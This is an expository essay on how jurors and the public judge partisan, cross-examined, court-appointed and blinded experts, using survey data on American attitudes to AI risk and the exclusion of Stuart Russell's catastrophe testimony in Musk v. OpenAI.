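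A surprising endorsement from a member of one's own party doesn't always persuade. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment by Zhou, who showed Republicans eight messages in favour of stronger government action on climate change, some from a Republican former congressman and some from a Democratic one. None of the messages increased support, and three reduced it. The Republican's messages failed even though he was arguing against his party's usual view. Perhaps readers thought he held that position because he had changed sides, not because the facts supported it.

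### Does AI risk divide Americans by party?

*Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a paper on immigration attitudes, summarises earlier research showing that politicians' cues matter most when an issue is complex and people know little about it. Citizens may also reject expert opinion when politicians they favour challenge it. AI risk seems likely to produce this reaction, but only if the parties send clear and opposite signals, which they have not quite done so far. Tech Brew (2025) describes a Republican Party split between populists and Silicon Valley's AI enthusiasts. In summer 2025, 99 senators voted against a moratorium that would have limited states' power to regulate AI.

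Whether voters divide by party over AI depends on the question. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that in June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use. Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats since 2021, but that gap had closed. Among all Americans, concern grew from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

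By September 2026 Democrats were more worried on two other measures. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults in which 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In the same month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans thought AI's risks were very serious. These gaps of 22 and 24 points may mean that the parties have moved apart since 2025. They may also come from differences in the questions, since a person can feel uneasy about AI in daily life without thinking its risks very serious.

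The parties largely agree on the goal most relevant to catastrophe. Labow reports that about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, want the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. The parties differ more over what to give up for it. A Politico poll described by Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, found that 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. A Republican who opposes a slowdown may therefore believe the experts who warn about AI but fear China more.

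The parties have also diverged over who deserves trust. The Washington Times (2026) reports on an Axios Harris poll in which Democrats and Republicans had roughly equal views of AI companies in 2024. By 2026, Republicans had grown more positive and Democrats had almost nothing favourable to say. But in Labow's poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent trusted the Republicans more.

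The evidence about party and AI all comes from surveys, which cannot show why the parties differ. Democrats may have turned against AI companies because President Trump supports the industry, because Democratic politicians criticise it, or because they have followed different news. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that Democratic supporters in the US and Green supporters in Germany were more likely to want AI systems moderated. Its explanation is that voters follow their parties' leaders, but the same pattern would appear if people chose parties that already shared their views.

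None of these surveys tested whether party cues change trust in an AI expert either. Testing this would take an experiment in which people read the same warning from the same scientist, with the scientist's party assigned at random. The studies of ballot propositions and climate messages suggest that a party label could matter a good deal, but they are only analogous evidence.

### When an AI company gives the warning

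A warning from an AI company is hard to classify. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. A slowdown would delay their products and could cost them sales, so the call looks like a statement against interest. If people respond to it as they did to the criminal who wanted tougher courts, it should be unusually persuasive.

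A company's warning about AI risk may also serve its own interests. Strict rules could protect a large firm, which can afford lawyers, audits and licences that a small competitor cannot. A slowdown could help a leading company stay ahead or give a trailing one time to catch up. Even describing the danger can work as advertising, because a model that could threaten humanity must be very capable. Senators who call such warnings rent-seeking mean that the company is trying to profit from the rules instead of the product.

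Which of these readings is right greatly affects how much the warning should change a listener's belief. In the earlier example, a warning from a company that would lose by giving it raised a listener's belief in the danger from 50 percent to 91 percent. If the company could gain favourable rules by warning, it might do so with probability 0.5 when the danger is real and 0.3 when it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.67, and the listener's belief should rise to only 63 percent.

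In the surveys, many Democrats already believe the warning but distrust the company giving it, while many Republicans like the company more and worry less about AI. A Democrat might therefore search harder for a hidden motive, and a Republican might be more impressed that a company they respect is worried. None of the surveys tested either effect.

A company's support for regulation in general doesn't show whether it fears the danger it describes or wants an advantage over its rivals, because companies with either motive would express it. Support for a rule that would reduce the danger but leave the company worse off than its rivals is better evidence of fear. An example is a law that lets outside testers delay releases by only the few largest developers, including this company. Suppose 60 percent of companies that mainly fear the danger would back such a law, compared with 10 percent of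 those that mainly want an advantage. Seeing the company back it should raise a listener's belief that fear is its main motive from 50 percent to 86 percent. Support for a rule that mostly burdens smaller rivals should lower that belief from 50 percent to 44 percent if 70 percent of the companies that mainly fear the danger and 90 percent of those that mainly want an advantage would back it.

An AI company's support for regulation is a statement against interest only if it could hurt the company. A company can safely endorse a bill that it expects to fail, so its lobbying when the bill is close to passing is better evidence of its views than its chief executive's speeches. Opposition to one bill is weak evidence that a company isn't worried about AI risk, because a worried company may think the bill is badly written. A company's decisions about its products also count, such as whether it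 delays a profitable model over a failed safety test while competitors keep releasing theirs.

Mixed motives are likely, and a company that wants favourable rules may still be right about the danger. A company that passes every test of sincerity can also be wrong, because its leaders may have spent years among people who share their fears. This kind of knowledge bias made the 1978 candidate seem sincere but unreliable. Leaders who support a rule that would hurt their company show that they believe the warning, but establishing that the danger is real takes other evidence, such as test results that outsiders can repeat.

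## What opposing, cross-examined and neutral experts change

Jurors can get help finding an expert's biases and mistakes. The opposing lawyer can cross-examine the expert or call another who disagrees, and a judge can appoint one who works for neither side. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court expected cross-examination and opposing evidence to protect jurors from bad science that judges admitted. Experiments only partly support that expectation.

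### Sensitization and scepticism

A procedure can make jurors better at telling strong expert evidence from weak, which psychologists call sensitization. It can also make them discount all expert evidence, which is scepticism. Scepticism does not make people more accurate, though it may look like good judgement.

Suppose one expert reports a sound safety test of an AI model, with a likelihood ratio of 4.5, and another reports a worthless test, with a ratio of 1. A juror who starts at 50 percent should move to 82 percent after the sound test and stay at 50 after the worthless one. A juror who can't tell the tests apart might go to 70 both times, which is 12 points too low for the sound test and 20 too high for the worthless one. If cross-examination makes this juror sceptical and both figures drop to 55, the errors become 27 and 5 points, and the total is still 32. If it instead helps the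 juror tell the tests apart, which is called sensitization, the figures might be 78 and 55, with errors of 4 and 5 points.

Expert testimony about eyewitnesses might make jurors better at spotting doubtful identifications, or it might make them stop trusting eyewitnesses. An experiment can separate these effects only if it varies the strength of the evidence as well as the procedure. Penrod and Cutler (1989), in *Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking*, found that most earlier studies had not done so. Convictions fell in those studies when a psychologist explained how memory can fail, but the drop could have come from either effect.

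With Hedy Dexter, they ran a better test, in which 538 students watched a video of a robbery trial that depended on one eyewitness. In some versions the robber wore a disguise and showed a weapon, the witness identified him 14 days later, and the police gave her suggestive instructions at the line-up. In others he had no disguise and hid the weapon, she identified him after two days, and the instructions were neutral. Without an expert, these conditions barely affected verdicts (d = 0.20), although jurors remembered them and knew that a disguise makes identification harder. When a defence psychologist explained in ordinary language how such conditions affect memory, their effect on verdicts grew to d = 0.94. The testimony had almost no effect on the overall conviction rate, so it sensitized jurors to the conditions rather than making them more sceptical of the witness in general.

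The prosecution had brought out that the psychologist had only ever testified for the defence and was earning about $60 an hour. Every juror who heard his testimony also heard this, so the experiment can't measure how much it reduced his influence, but it didn't stop jurors from using what he taught them. Statistics interfered more. When he also quoted figures from experiments, the effect of the conditions on verdicts fell to d = 0.08, but this comparison is rough because only about 27 people saw each version of the video.

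### Opposing experts

In a follow-up with 290 students, Cutler, Dexter and Penrod compared several kinds of expert advice in the same trial. Without an expert, 57 percent of the students convicted, compared with 42 percent when the two sides' psychologists disagreed and 30 percent when the judge appointed the psychologist. The court's expert gave the same testimony as the defence's, but the defence's expert caused no significant scepticism when he testified alone.

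Opposing experts were the only form of advice that produced statistically significant sensitization, and they also produced scepticism. Penrod and Cutler suggest that jurors looked harder at the eyewitness evidence because both sides had gone to the trouble of hiring psychologists. The prosecution's expert had also admitted under cross-examination that most experimental psychologists agreed with the defence's expert. Jurors therefore learned how opinion in the field was divided, which two opposing witnesses usually obscure. The fall in convictions, from 57 to 42 percent, is less certain. With about 48 people receiving each kind of advice, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

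Jurors in that trial had to judge an eyewitness, which is easier than judging an expert's own research. Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested the harder task in 2008. Members of the public read a trial transcript in which a defence expert relied on research of better or worse quality. Some read no reply, some read an ordinary prosecution expert, and others read a prosecution expert who discussed the methods behind the defence's research. An opposing expert of either kind led to more guilty verdicts whether the defence's research was good or bad, so jurors became more sceptical without becoming more sensitive to the quality of the research. Kovera explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* that the disagreement made jurors doubt whether other scientists accepted the research, and then doubt both experts.

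The two findings are compatible. The eyewitness experts taught jurors what to look for, and jurors could then check the case themselves for a disguise or a long delay. Levett and Kovera's jurors had to decide which scientist was right about a point of method, with no independent way to check.

If scepticism of this kind lets any critic lower belief by the same amount, a company facing a sound safety test gains as much by hiring one as a company facing a worthless test. Levett, in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, ran three more studies to find out why the safeguard failed. Kovera reports one improvement that worked, in which the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in a study and how they undermined its conclusions.

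### Cross-examination

Some research weaknesses are easier to explain than others. Suppose a company reports that a model with a new safety filter rarely gave users dangerous instructions. If nobody tested the model without the filter, the study has no control group, and the filter may have done nothing. If the company compared the filtered model with an older, unfiltered one, the study has a confound, because the result may come from the newer model instead of the filter. If the graders knew which answers came from the filtered model, the testing was not blind, and their hopes may have affected the grades.

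Kovera reports that well-informed cross-examination helped jurors notice a missing control group. It did not help them see that a study failed to measure what it claimed to, or that a psychological test was unreliable. Most people probably know from everyday life why a comparison is needed, whereas the other faults take more explaining than a lawyer can do by asking questions.

Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* describes a 2019 experiment by Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Kovera with 192 mock jurors. Depending on the version, a psychologist had tested someone's intelligence with a good test given blind, a good test given when she already expected a certain result, or an unreliable test given blind. Under cross-examination, she said how reliable the test was and, in the version with expectations, admitted that they could have made the result invalid.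 These admissions were clearer than most lawyers could hope to get, but the cross-examination did not help jurors judge the test. Each version had at most about 32 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

Lawyers must also notice a flaw before they can ask about it. Chorn and Kovera asked 95 attorneys to rate the testing, and their ratings reflected the test's reliability but not whether the psychologist was blind to the expected result. In earlier research that Kovera describes, 95 percent of attorneys said they would ask the judge to exclude an opponent's expert, however good the expert's study was. They also questioned the sound study's design as often as the flawed ones', and questions asked of every expert can't help jurors tell which one to doubt.

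Jurors may find questions about the expert's judgement easier to use. Thompson and Scurich (2019), in *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science*, tested jurors at a county courthouse, who found a forensic dentist less credible after a lawyer questioned him about the subjectivity of his conclusions and his exposure to irrelevant information that could have biased him. But a more careful dentist might have lost as much credibility under the same questions.

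### Penalties, checks and reasons

Nobody knows the correct verdict in most trials, so it is hard to tell whether experts made jurors more accurate. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, avoided this problem by using maths questions with two answer choices. Participants had 60 seconds for each question, gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave questions blank.

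For each question, the experimenter picked two participants at random as experts, showed them the correct answer, and let each recommend either option. One expert gained 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who answered wrongly. The other expert's payments were the reverse. Listeners knew that the experts had opposite interests, but not which expert gained when they answered correctly. Some groups had a rule that could restrain lying, such as a fine or a chance that the experimenter would replace a false statement with the truth. In other groups, listeners read a written exchange of reasons between the experts.

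The table shows average earnings per question in cents. Weaker participants scored below the group's median on the maths part of the SAT, a college entrance exam, and stronger participants scored above it. The figures are estimates from a statistical model, which is why one exceeds the 50-cent maximum.

| Condition | Weaker at maths | Stronger at maths | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
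| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Two opposed experts | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Opposed experts, $15 fine for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| Opposed experts, $1 fine for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Opposed experts, statements always checked | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| Opposed experts, 50% chance of a check | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
| Opposed experts exchanging reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |

Opposed experts alone did not help the people who most needed it. Those people earned 7 cents, which means they were right about 57 percent of the time if they answered every question. With a $15 fine, their accuracy rose to 85 percent.

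An expert who profits from mistakes gains 50 cents instead of losing 50 for each listener fooled, a difference of a dollar. With the usual 11 listeners, a lie can bring in at most $11, so a $15 fine should stop all lying. A $1 fine should deter the expert only if the lie would fool at most one person. Boudreau and McCubbins therefore expected small fines to leave weaker participants behind, but the $1 fine worked almost as well as the $15 one. Perhaps the experts disliked lying once the rules punished it, or doubted that they would fool many people.

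Of these conditions, the exchange of reasons is most like a debate between expert witnesses. It raised earnings for weaker and stronger participants alike, but on hard questions people earned 12 cents, compared with 13 when the experts gave no reasons. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the arguments about hard questions were too difficult to follow, or turned into accusations of lying. They also conclude that exchanging reasons closed the gap between weaker and stronger participants, but the evidence is weak. The gap was 7 cents, the same as without experts. When experts had to pay a dollar for each reason, it rose to 11 cents, close to the 12 cents under competition alone. The gap was not statistically significant in either version of the exchange, partly because these estimates were less precise.

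A safeguard that works only some of the time may do harm. When statements had a 50 percent chance of being checked, people lost 9 cents on each hard question, which was worse than guessing, possibly because they trusted statements that nobody had checked. Adding a $1 fine for anyone caught lying turned that loss into a gain of 43 cents, but a $2 fine produced a gain of only 14 cents. These results are erratic, so they warrant caution.

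*Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) found that competition between two experts produced more truth-telling than game theory predicts. Agreement between the experts was useful to listeners, who tended to believe them when both told the truth and were mostly right to do so. When two opposed experts agree, one of them must be speaking against their own interest, so a point that both a company's witness and its critic accept deserves more weight than anything they dispute.

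The experiment is also a poor model of paid experts because its experts saw the right answer, so they could mislead people only by lying. Experts with adversarial allegiance believe what they say, so a penalty for lying would not remove their bias. Checking an expert's claim requires someone else who knows the answer. An outside laboratory could find it by repeating an AI company's safety test, but it could not check a long-range forecast this way.

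### Court-appointed experts

Court appointment is meant to remove the payer's interest rather than expose it. In US federal courts, Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint an expert at a party's request or on the judge's own initiative. The judge first asks whether the parties object and may invite nominations, but can choose any willing expert. The judge explains what the court wants to know, and the expert reports to both sides. Either side may question the expert under oath before trial, call the expert as a witness and cross-examine. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert, in shares the judge sets. The judge may tell the jury about the appointment, and both sides can still present their own experts.

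Neither side picks a court-appointed expert, so expert shopping can't affect the choice, and the expert has no client to please. But a judge who appoints a well-known pessimist or optimist about AI has largely chosen the opinion as well. Inviting nominations helps, and so would appointing several experts, at greater cost. International scientific panels on AI raise the same question of who appoints their members.

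Another objection is that jurors will give the court's expert too much weight because the expert seems neutral. The Jury Expert's *Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (2013) notes that people presume court-appointed experts in mental health cases to be objective and generally reliable, and so expect one neutral expert's opinion to resemble another's. But neutral experts can still be wrong. In the safeguards example, two honest experts working independently would contradict each other in 32 percent of cases if the claim is true and 42 percent if it is false.

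Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991), in *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, tested for this aura by showing 686 registered voters a video of a rape trial. The expert testified about either rape trauma syndrome, a pattern of reactions among victims, or a polygraph test. The researchers varied whether the testimony was adversarial or neutral, and one-sided or balanced. A control group heard no expert.

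Jurors gave neutral testimony no more weight than adversarial testimony, and hearing it did not lower their view of the trial's fairness or the judge's competence. But the 540 jurors who deliberated were less responsive to the content of the testimony when the expert was neutral. Whether the account was one-sided or balanced made less difference to them than it did when the expert was adversarial.

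The results on weight differed in the eyewitness experiment with 290 students, where the court's expert reduced convictions sharply while the same testimony from the defence's expert had little overall effect. But the court's expert produced scepticism without significant sensitization, so neither experiment found that a neutral expert helped jurors use the content of the testimony. Penrod and Cutler suggest that when only the judge questions a witness, jurors may consider that testimony separately from the rest of the evidence. People may also examine testimony less closely when they see no reason to suspect it. If so, a court that appoints an expert should make sure that both sides' lawyers cross-examine the expert.

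Judges seldom use their power to appoint experts. A guide from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, advises judges to consider an appointment when the parties' experts are in extreme disagreement, but adds that they may refuse even then. A separate report from the center lists reasons for their reluctance, including respect for the adversarial system, difficulty finding a suitable expert and arranging payment, and recognising the need too late. By contrast, an economic model in *Optimal Resort to Court-Appointed Experts* suggests that judges may appoint experts too often and leave too much of the work to them, which adds cost and delay. *John H. Wigmore on the Abolition of Partisan Experts* favours an open contest of opinions in criminal cases and suggests that court-appointed experts may suit civil and family cases better.

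### Blinded experts

A blinded expert works for one side without knowing which. Robertson (2010), in *Blind Expertise*, proposed the idea partly because court appointment had never caught on, and it needs no decision from a judge. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, a page that promotes the method, explains how it works:

1. A lawyer tells an intermediary what qualifications the expert needs and supplies a file on the case. Neither the court nor the opponent has to know.
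2. The intermediary chooses a qualified expert who is willing to testify for either side. Robertson suggests choosing at random from a list of competent people.
3. The expert reads the file, asks for anything missing and writes an opinion without learning who the client is.
4. The lawyer reads the opinion and decides whether to use it. If so, the expert learns which side is paying and prepares to testify, but the main opinion is already in writing.

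Under blinding, the lawyer no longer chooses the witness, and the expert has no side to please while forming the opinion. The lawyer still chooses whether to disclose the opinion, but this matters less than it seems if each side consults only one blinded expert. In the safeguards example, a favourable opinion from the plaintiff's blinded expert has the same ratio, 2.67, as one from an expert chosen at random.

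A lawyer who kept asking blinded experts until one agreed would revive expert shopping. The Civil Jury Project's version forbids a second request. Robertson would allow it, but a party that uses a favourable blinded opinion would have to disclose all the others it had obtained. If one expert rejects the plaintiff's claim and the next supports it, a juror who hears about both should lower their confidence in the claim from 50 percent to 43 percent. The plaintiff would therefore do better to disclose neither opinion and hire an ordinary expert.

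Gelbach objected that a party could still benefit from requesting another blinded opinion after a rejection if experts made one kind of error much more often than the other. If experts support 40 percent of true claims but only 5 percent of false ones, a rejection followed by support should raise a juror's confidence that the claim is true from 50 percent to 83 percent. Robertson replied that few expert opinions have known error rates, and that jurors who hear every blinded opinion are not misled either way.

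He also argues that two sides using blinded experts can do better than one neutral expert. Suppose experts are wrong 5 percent of the time, independently of one another. A single court-appointed expert then misleads the jury in one case in 20. If each side consults one blinded expert and reveals only favourable opinions, only the wrong side will have an expert to present in one case in 400. In about 10 percent of cases, both sides or neither will have one, and jurors must rely on the other evidence. Experts who have read the same mistaken papers would be wrong together more often than independent experts.

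In Robertson and Yokum's staged malpractice trial, a blinded expert roughly doubled the odds of a favourable verdict for the side that had one. The researchers had made the doctor's care negligent, but only 46 percent of mock jurors found negligence when neither side had a blinded expert. From that baseline, doubled odds would mean about 63 percent finding negligence when the plaintiff had the blinded expert and about 30 percent when the defence did. Average damages awards moved by more than $100,000. The researchers also varied whether the judge explained blinding to the jury, and concluded that a blinded expert could be worth using even without that explanation.

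That response may be about the right size. In the safeguards example, an expert chosen after a search through five candidates has a ratio of 1.20, so replacing that expert with a blinded one would multiply the odds by 2.2. Those figures are invented, but the comparison suggests that jurors were not just impressed by the word "blinded". They distinguished a less biased source from a more biased one, which is a form of sensitization. The experiment did not show that they could distinguish a correct opinion from a mistaken one, since the care was negligent and a blinded defence expert still made jurors less likely to say so. Blinding improves verdicts only if blinded experts are right more often than ordinary ones.

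Other objections concern how the review is arranged. The lawyer assembles the file and could leave out awkward facts, although the expert can ask for more and the opponent can point out omissions in court. The expert may also guess the client from how the file presents the case. And the intermediary depends on lawyers for business, much as a retained expert does. The Civil Jury Project's answer is for the intermediary to serve a balance of plaintiffs and defendants, and to keep staff who choose experts apart from staff who deal with lawyers. It says a lawyer who uses the opinion pays no more than for an ordinary expert, but a lawyer who rejects it has still paid for the review.

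### Joint questioning

Joint questioning, also called concurrent evidence or "hot-tubbing", is best known from Australian courts, where it usually takes place before a judge sitting without a jury. Before the trial, the experts meet without the lawyers and write a statement of what they agree and disagree about. At the hearing they take the oath together. The judge works through the disagreements one at a time, the experts answer and question each other, and the lawyers then ask their own questions.

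Each side still selects and pays its expert, so joint questioning does not remove selection. It may weaken the paying side's influence on testimony, because an expert is less likely to exaggerate in front of a colleague who knows the subject. The written statement also separates agreed facts from disputed ones, which is valuable because agreement between opposed experts is strong evidence. But a confident or eminent expert may dominate a more careful one, and experts who share a mistaken assumption will agree on it. The judge must also know enough to lead the discussion. Boudreau and McCubbins did not test joint questioning, but the exchange of reasons in their experiment was similar. It did not help with hard questions, which suggests that joint questioning may not help when listeners can't follow the dispute.

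| Procedure | Selection by the parties | Influence of the payer | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing experts and cross-examination | Remains | Remains, though the other side can point it out | Jurors may doubt both experts equally |
| Court appointment | Removed | Removed | The judge may pick an unrepresentative expert |
| Blinding | Removed, unless a party consults several experts in secret | Removed until the opinion is in writing | The lawyer controls the file |
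| Joint questioning | Remains | Probably reduced | The more forceful expert may dominate |

### Deliberation

Most of these experiments recorded individual decisions, so they don't measure the effects of deliberation. Penrod and Cutler cite a study by Anne Maass and colleagues in which expert testimony about eyewitnesses influenced people more after they had deliberated. That added influence is helpful only if the testimony is good. Brekke and colleagues found that deliberating jurors responded less to the content of neutral testimony than to the content of adversarial testimony. In research by Salerno and colleagues, by contrast, discussing the experts' credentials helped groups settle on the stronger science.

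*Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016) extended the malpractice research to group discussion. Blinding still had a very large effect, and jurors found blinded experts more credible. In a separate criminal case, with no reported group discussion, a blinded defence expert made mock jurors more likely to choose a not-guilty verdict, but a blinded prosecution expert did not have a similar effect. This may be because the defence needs only to create a reasonable doubt.

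Other facts of the malpractice case and competing cultural values were also prominent in the discussions. An unbiased expert can tell a jury what usually happens when a doctor delays a scan, but the jurors still have to agree on how much care a patient has a right to expect.

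## Paid experts on AI risk in court

In an American trial, the judge decides whether jurors may hear an expert, so the judge is usually the first lay person to assess a paid expert on AI risk. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, Elon Musk's lawyers hired a leading computer scientist to testify about the dangers of AI. The judge let jurors hear most of his opinions but excluded his warning of catastrophe. The jury then decided the case on a question unrelated to AI risk.

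### The judge as gatekeeper

Gatekeeping is a judge's decision on whether the jury may hear an expert. In federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the test. The witness must have expert knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, and the side that calls the witness must show that each of these statements is more likely true than not:

- The expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
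- The opinion rests on sufficient facts or data.
- The expert reached it by reliable principles and methods.
- The expert applied those methods reliably to the case.

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether an expert's method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it produces errors and whether the field accepts it. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to screen testimony to experts who rely on experience instead of science.

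Rule 403 lets a judge exclude any relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs what the evidence could prove. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial when it sways jurors for a reason unconnected to the disputed fact, such as fear. Suppose the other evidence should leave jurors 40 percent sure that a company broke a promise, and testimony about a terrifying but unrelated danger raises that to 55 percent. The testimony is equally likely whether or not the company broke the promise (a likelihood ratio of 1), so the entire 15-point increase is an error.

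An expert's fee is not normally a reason for exclusion under either rule. Lawyers raise it in front of the jury, as a reason to give the testimony less weight. The judge has to decide whether an AI expert's method is sound, though not whether the expert is right. For a judge with no training in AI, this is close to the task that Goldman and Levy considered so hard for novices. Such judges are likely to fall back on some of the same evidence as other novices, such as degrees, publications and years of experience.

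### Russell's four opinions

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and put $38 million into it in its early years. In 2024 he sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, its president, Greg Brockman, and the company itself, claiming that they had betrayed its charitable purpose to enrich insiders. He later added Microsoft as a defendant, alleging that it had helped them. OpenAI's lawyers answered that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever. They said the suit was meant to slow OpenAI's growth and help Musk's AI company, xAI, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026).

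The case was therefore about promises, donations and control of a company. Musk's side brought in the dangers of AI to explain why a charity should be developing it. Their expert was Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and an author of a widely used AI textbook. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed on 25 March, lists the four opinions he wanted to give:

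1. AI is a powerful technology that can transform society.
2. Without investment and progress in understanding and controlling AI, it poses substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and effects on whole systems.
3. Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) despite the risks.
4. If people do not deal adequately with the risks, they could become catastrophic.

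OpenAI asked the judge to exclude all of them. She found Russell qualified, noting that he had studied AI for nearly fifty years and published extensively on it, including on safety. OpenAI also objected that he had not examined its safety practices, but she thought his general opinions could still help jurors decide whether the company had broken its commitments by pursuing profit. She did not think the opinions were unfairly prejudicial, given that Musk had started a for-profit AI company himself.

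OpenAI separately objected to the opinion about incentives, saying it rested on Russell's "say-so" and an anonymous news article. The judge relied on Russell's experience, his policy work and the evidence he cited of massive private investment. This is a generous reading of Russell's expertise, because economists and political scientists study the pressures on companies and governments as much as computer scientists do. Martire's distinction between a general field and a particular claim applies here. The judge also counted Russell's co-founding of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI as relevant experience, but a juror could equally take it as a sign that he had a settled public position.

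### Why the judge excluded the catastrophe opinion

At a hearing on 13 March, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell put the risk to humankind at 1 to 3 percent a year for ten years. That would compound to between 10 and 26 percent over the decade. Local News Matters reports that the lawyer saw no scientific basis for the figure and warned that it would make jurors worry about themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers replied that Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that the risk existed.

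They confirmed that Russell did not adopt the probabilities as his own, and Gonzalez Rogers excluded the opinion. She wrote that an expert cannot be a "conduit" for hearsay, meaning statements other people made outside court. She added that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the opinion's value to the extent that it relied on unsupported probabilities. Under Rule 703, experts may rely on hearsay if others in their field reasonably would, but they are supposed to apply their own expertise to it. OpenAI objected that Russell had not analysed these numbers himself.

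The judge was more lenient with Paul Wazzan, Musk's damages expert, who estimated that 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions. His four factors were Musk's share of the early funding, the stake the founders proposed for Musk in 2017, Musk's current stake in xAI and his nonfinancial help. OpenAI's side objected that this was not an accepted method and that Wazzan had picked convenient factors. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the issue was not whether she agreed with him. She reasoned that experts in uncertain fields often produce novel hypotheses, and that his choice of factors affected the weight of his testimony, not whether jurors could hear it.

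Nobody can easily check Wazzan's range, but he had produced it himself and explained each step. By that standard, a forecaster who built an extinction estimate from stated assumptions and defended it as her own would have a better chance than Russell had. She would still struggle with the *Daubert* questions, because nobody knows the error rate of such forecasts, and a good record on short-run questions would not establish it. A researcher who had run a survey of AI scientists could more easily testify about it, but the results would prove only what the scientists believe.

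Russell's refusal to adopt the numbers therefore counted against him in court, although it was probably good scientific practice. An expert who claimed a precise figure would have avoided the hearsay objection but would have had to defend the figure.

### The argument over extinction

The opinion that the judge excluded contains no number, but Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, took the ruling to cover only numerical odds. He prepared a slide for Russell's testimony that mentioned the risk of a catastrophic event. OpenAI objected to the slide on 30 April, before the jury came in. Piedmont Exedra reports that the judge then barred Russell from discussing catastrophe or extinction at all.

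The judge's emphasis had shifted since her written order in March, which dealt with unreliable probabilities. She now said, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." A better method would have answered the earlier objection, but it could not have made extinction relevant to a trial about a charity's promises. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that she said a federal court might one day hold a trial about AI's harm to humanity.

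Molo argued that it was ironic to keep scientifically accepted risks from the jury when OpenAI presents itself as a company trying to prevent them. "We all could die because of AI," he said. The judge replied that he might believe that, but his client, Musk, was building a company in the same field. She said she suspected that plenty of people would not want Musk in charge of humanity's future either.

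Molo had a point, because OpenAI's founders had said they wanted to develop AGI safely, and a greater danger would make abandoning that aim more serious. But whether Altman and Brockman broke a promise depends on what the founders said and did, not on whether their fears were correct. If they were equally likely to have broken it whether or not AI could cause extinction, Russell's opinion on extinction had a likelihood ratio of 1 on that question, meaning it was not evidence either way. It would also have been frightening, and Rule 403 exists to exclude evidence that has little value as proof but could cause unfair prejudice.

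The judge's remark to Molo that Russell could testify "to the risks I've found credible" is harder to defend. Under Rule 702, she should assess the basis of an opinion, not decide whether she believes it. She said this in the middle of an argument, and her written order stays closer to the rule. Still, a lay judge who doubts a conclusion may find it easier to see faults in the reasoning behind it, and the ruling on Russell shows how hard it can be to separate the two judgments.

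Jurors heard about extinction anyway, from Musk. He testified that AI could cure diseases and make everyone wealthy, but that "it could also kill everyone". The journalist Adi Robertson (2026), who covered the trial live, reports that when the judge asked Musk to sum up the plot of *Terminator* in one sentence, he answered that the worst case was that AI kills us all. The gatekeeping rules for experts did not cover Musk, who was describing his own fears and motives. Jurors heard the most alarming claim in the case from a competitor of OpenAI, and the scientist who could have explained or qualified it had to leave it out.

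OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, could at least test Musk's knowledge. Musk told him that OpenAI couldn't be safe because it sought a profit. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), Savitt then asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Musk asked, "Why would it be a card?", although his own company publishes equivalent documents called "model cards".

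### What jurors heard from Russell

Russell testified on 4 May, and Musk's side had 30 minutes to question him. According to techyes' *Individual vs. systemic risk* (2026), he spent much of that time on a general survey of AI's risks, starting with algorithms that discriminate and chatbots that reinforce delusions, then turning to job losses. OpenAI's side objected that this was speculative, and the judge told Musk's lawyer to move on. When the lawyer asked about jobs again, she upheld another objection. She also struck out Russell's mention of Mythos, an Anthropic model, because it went beyond the agreed scope of his testimony.

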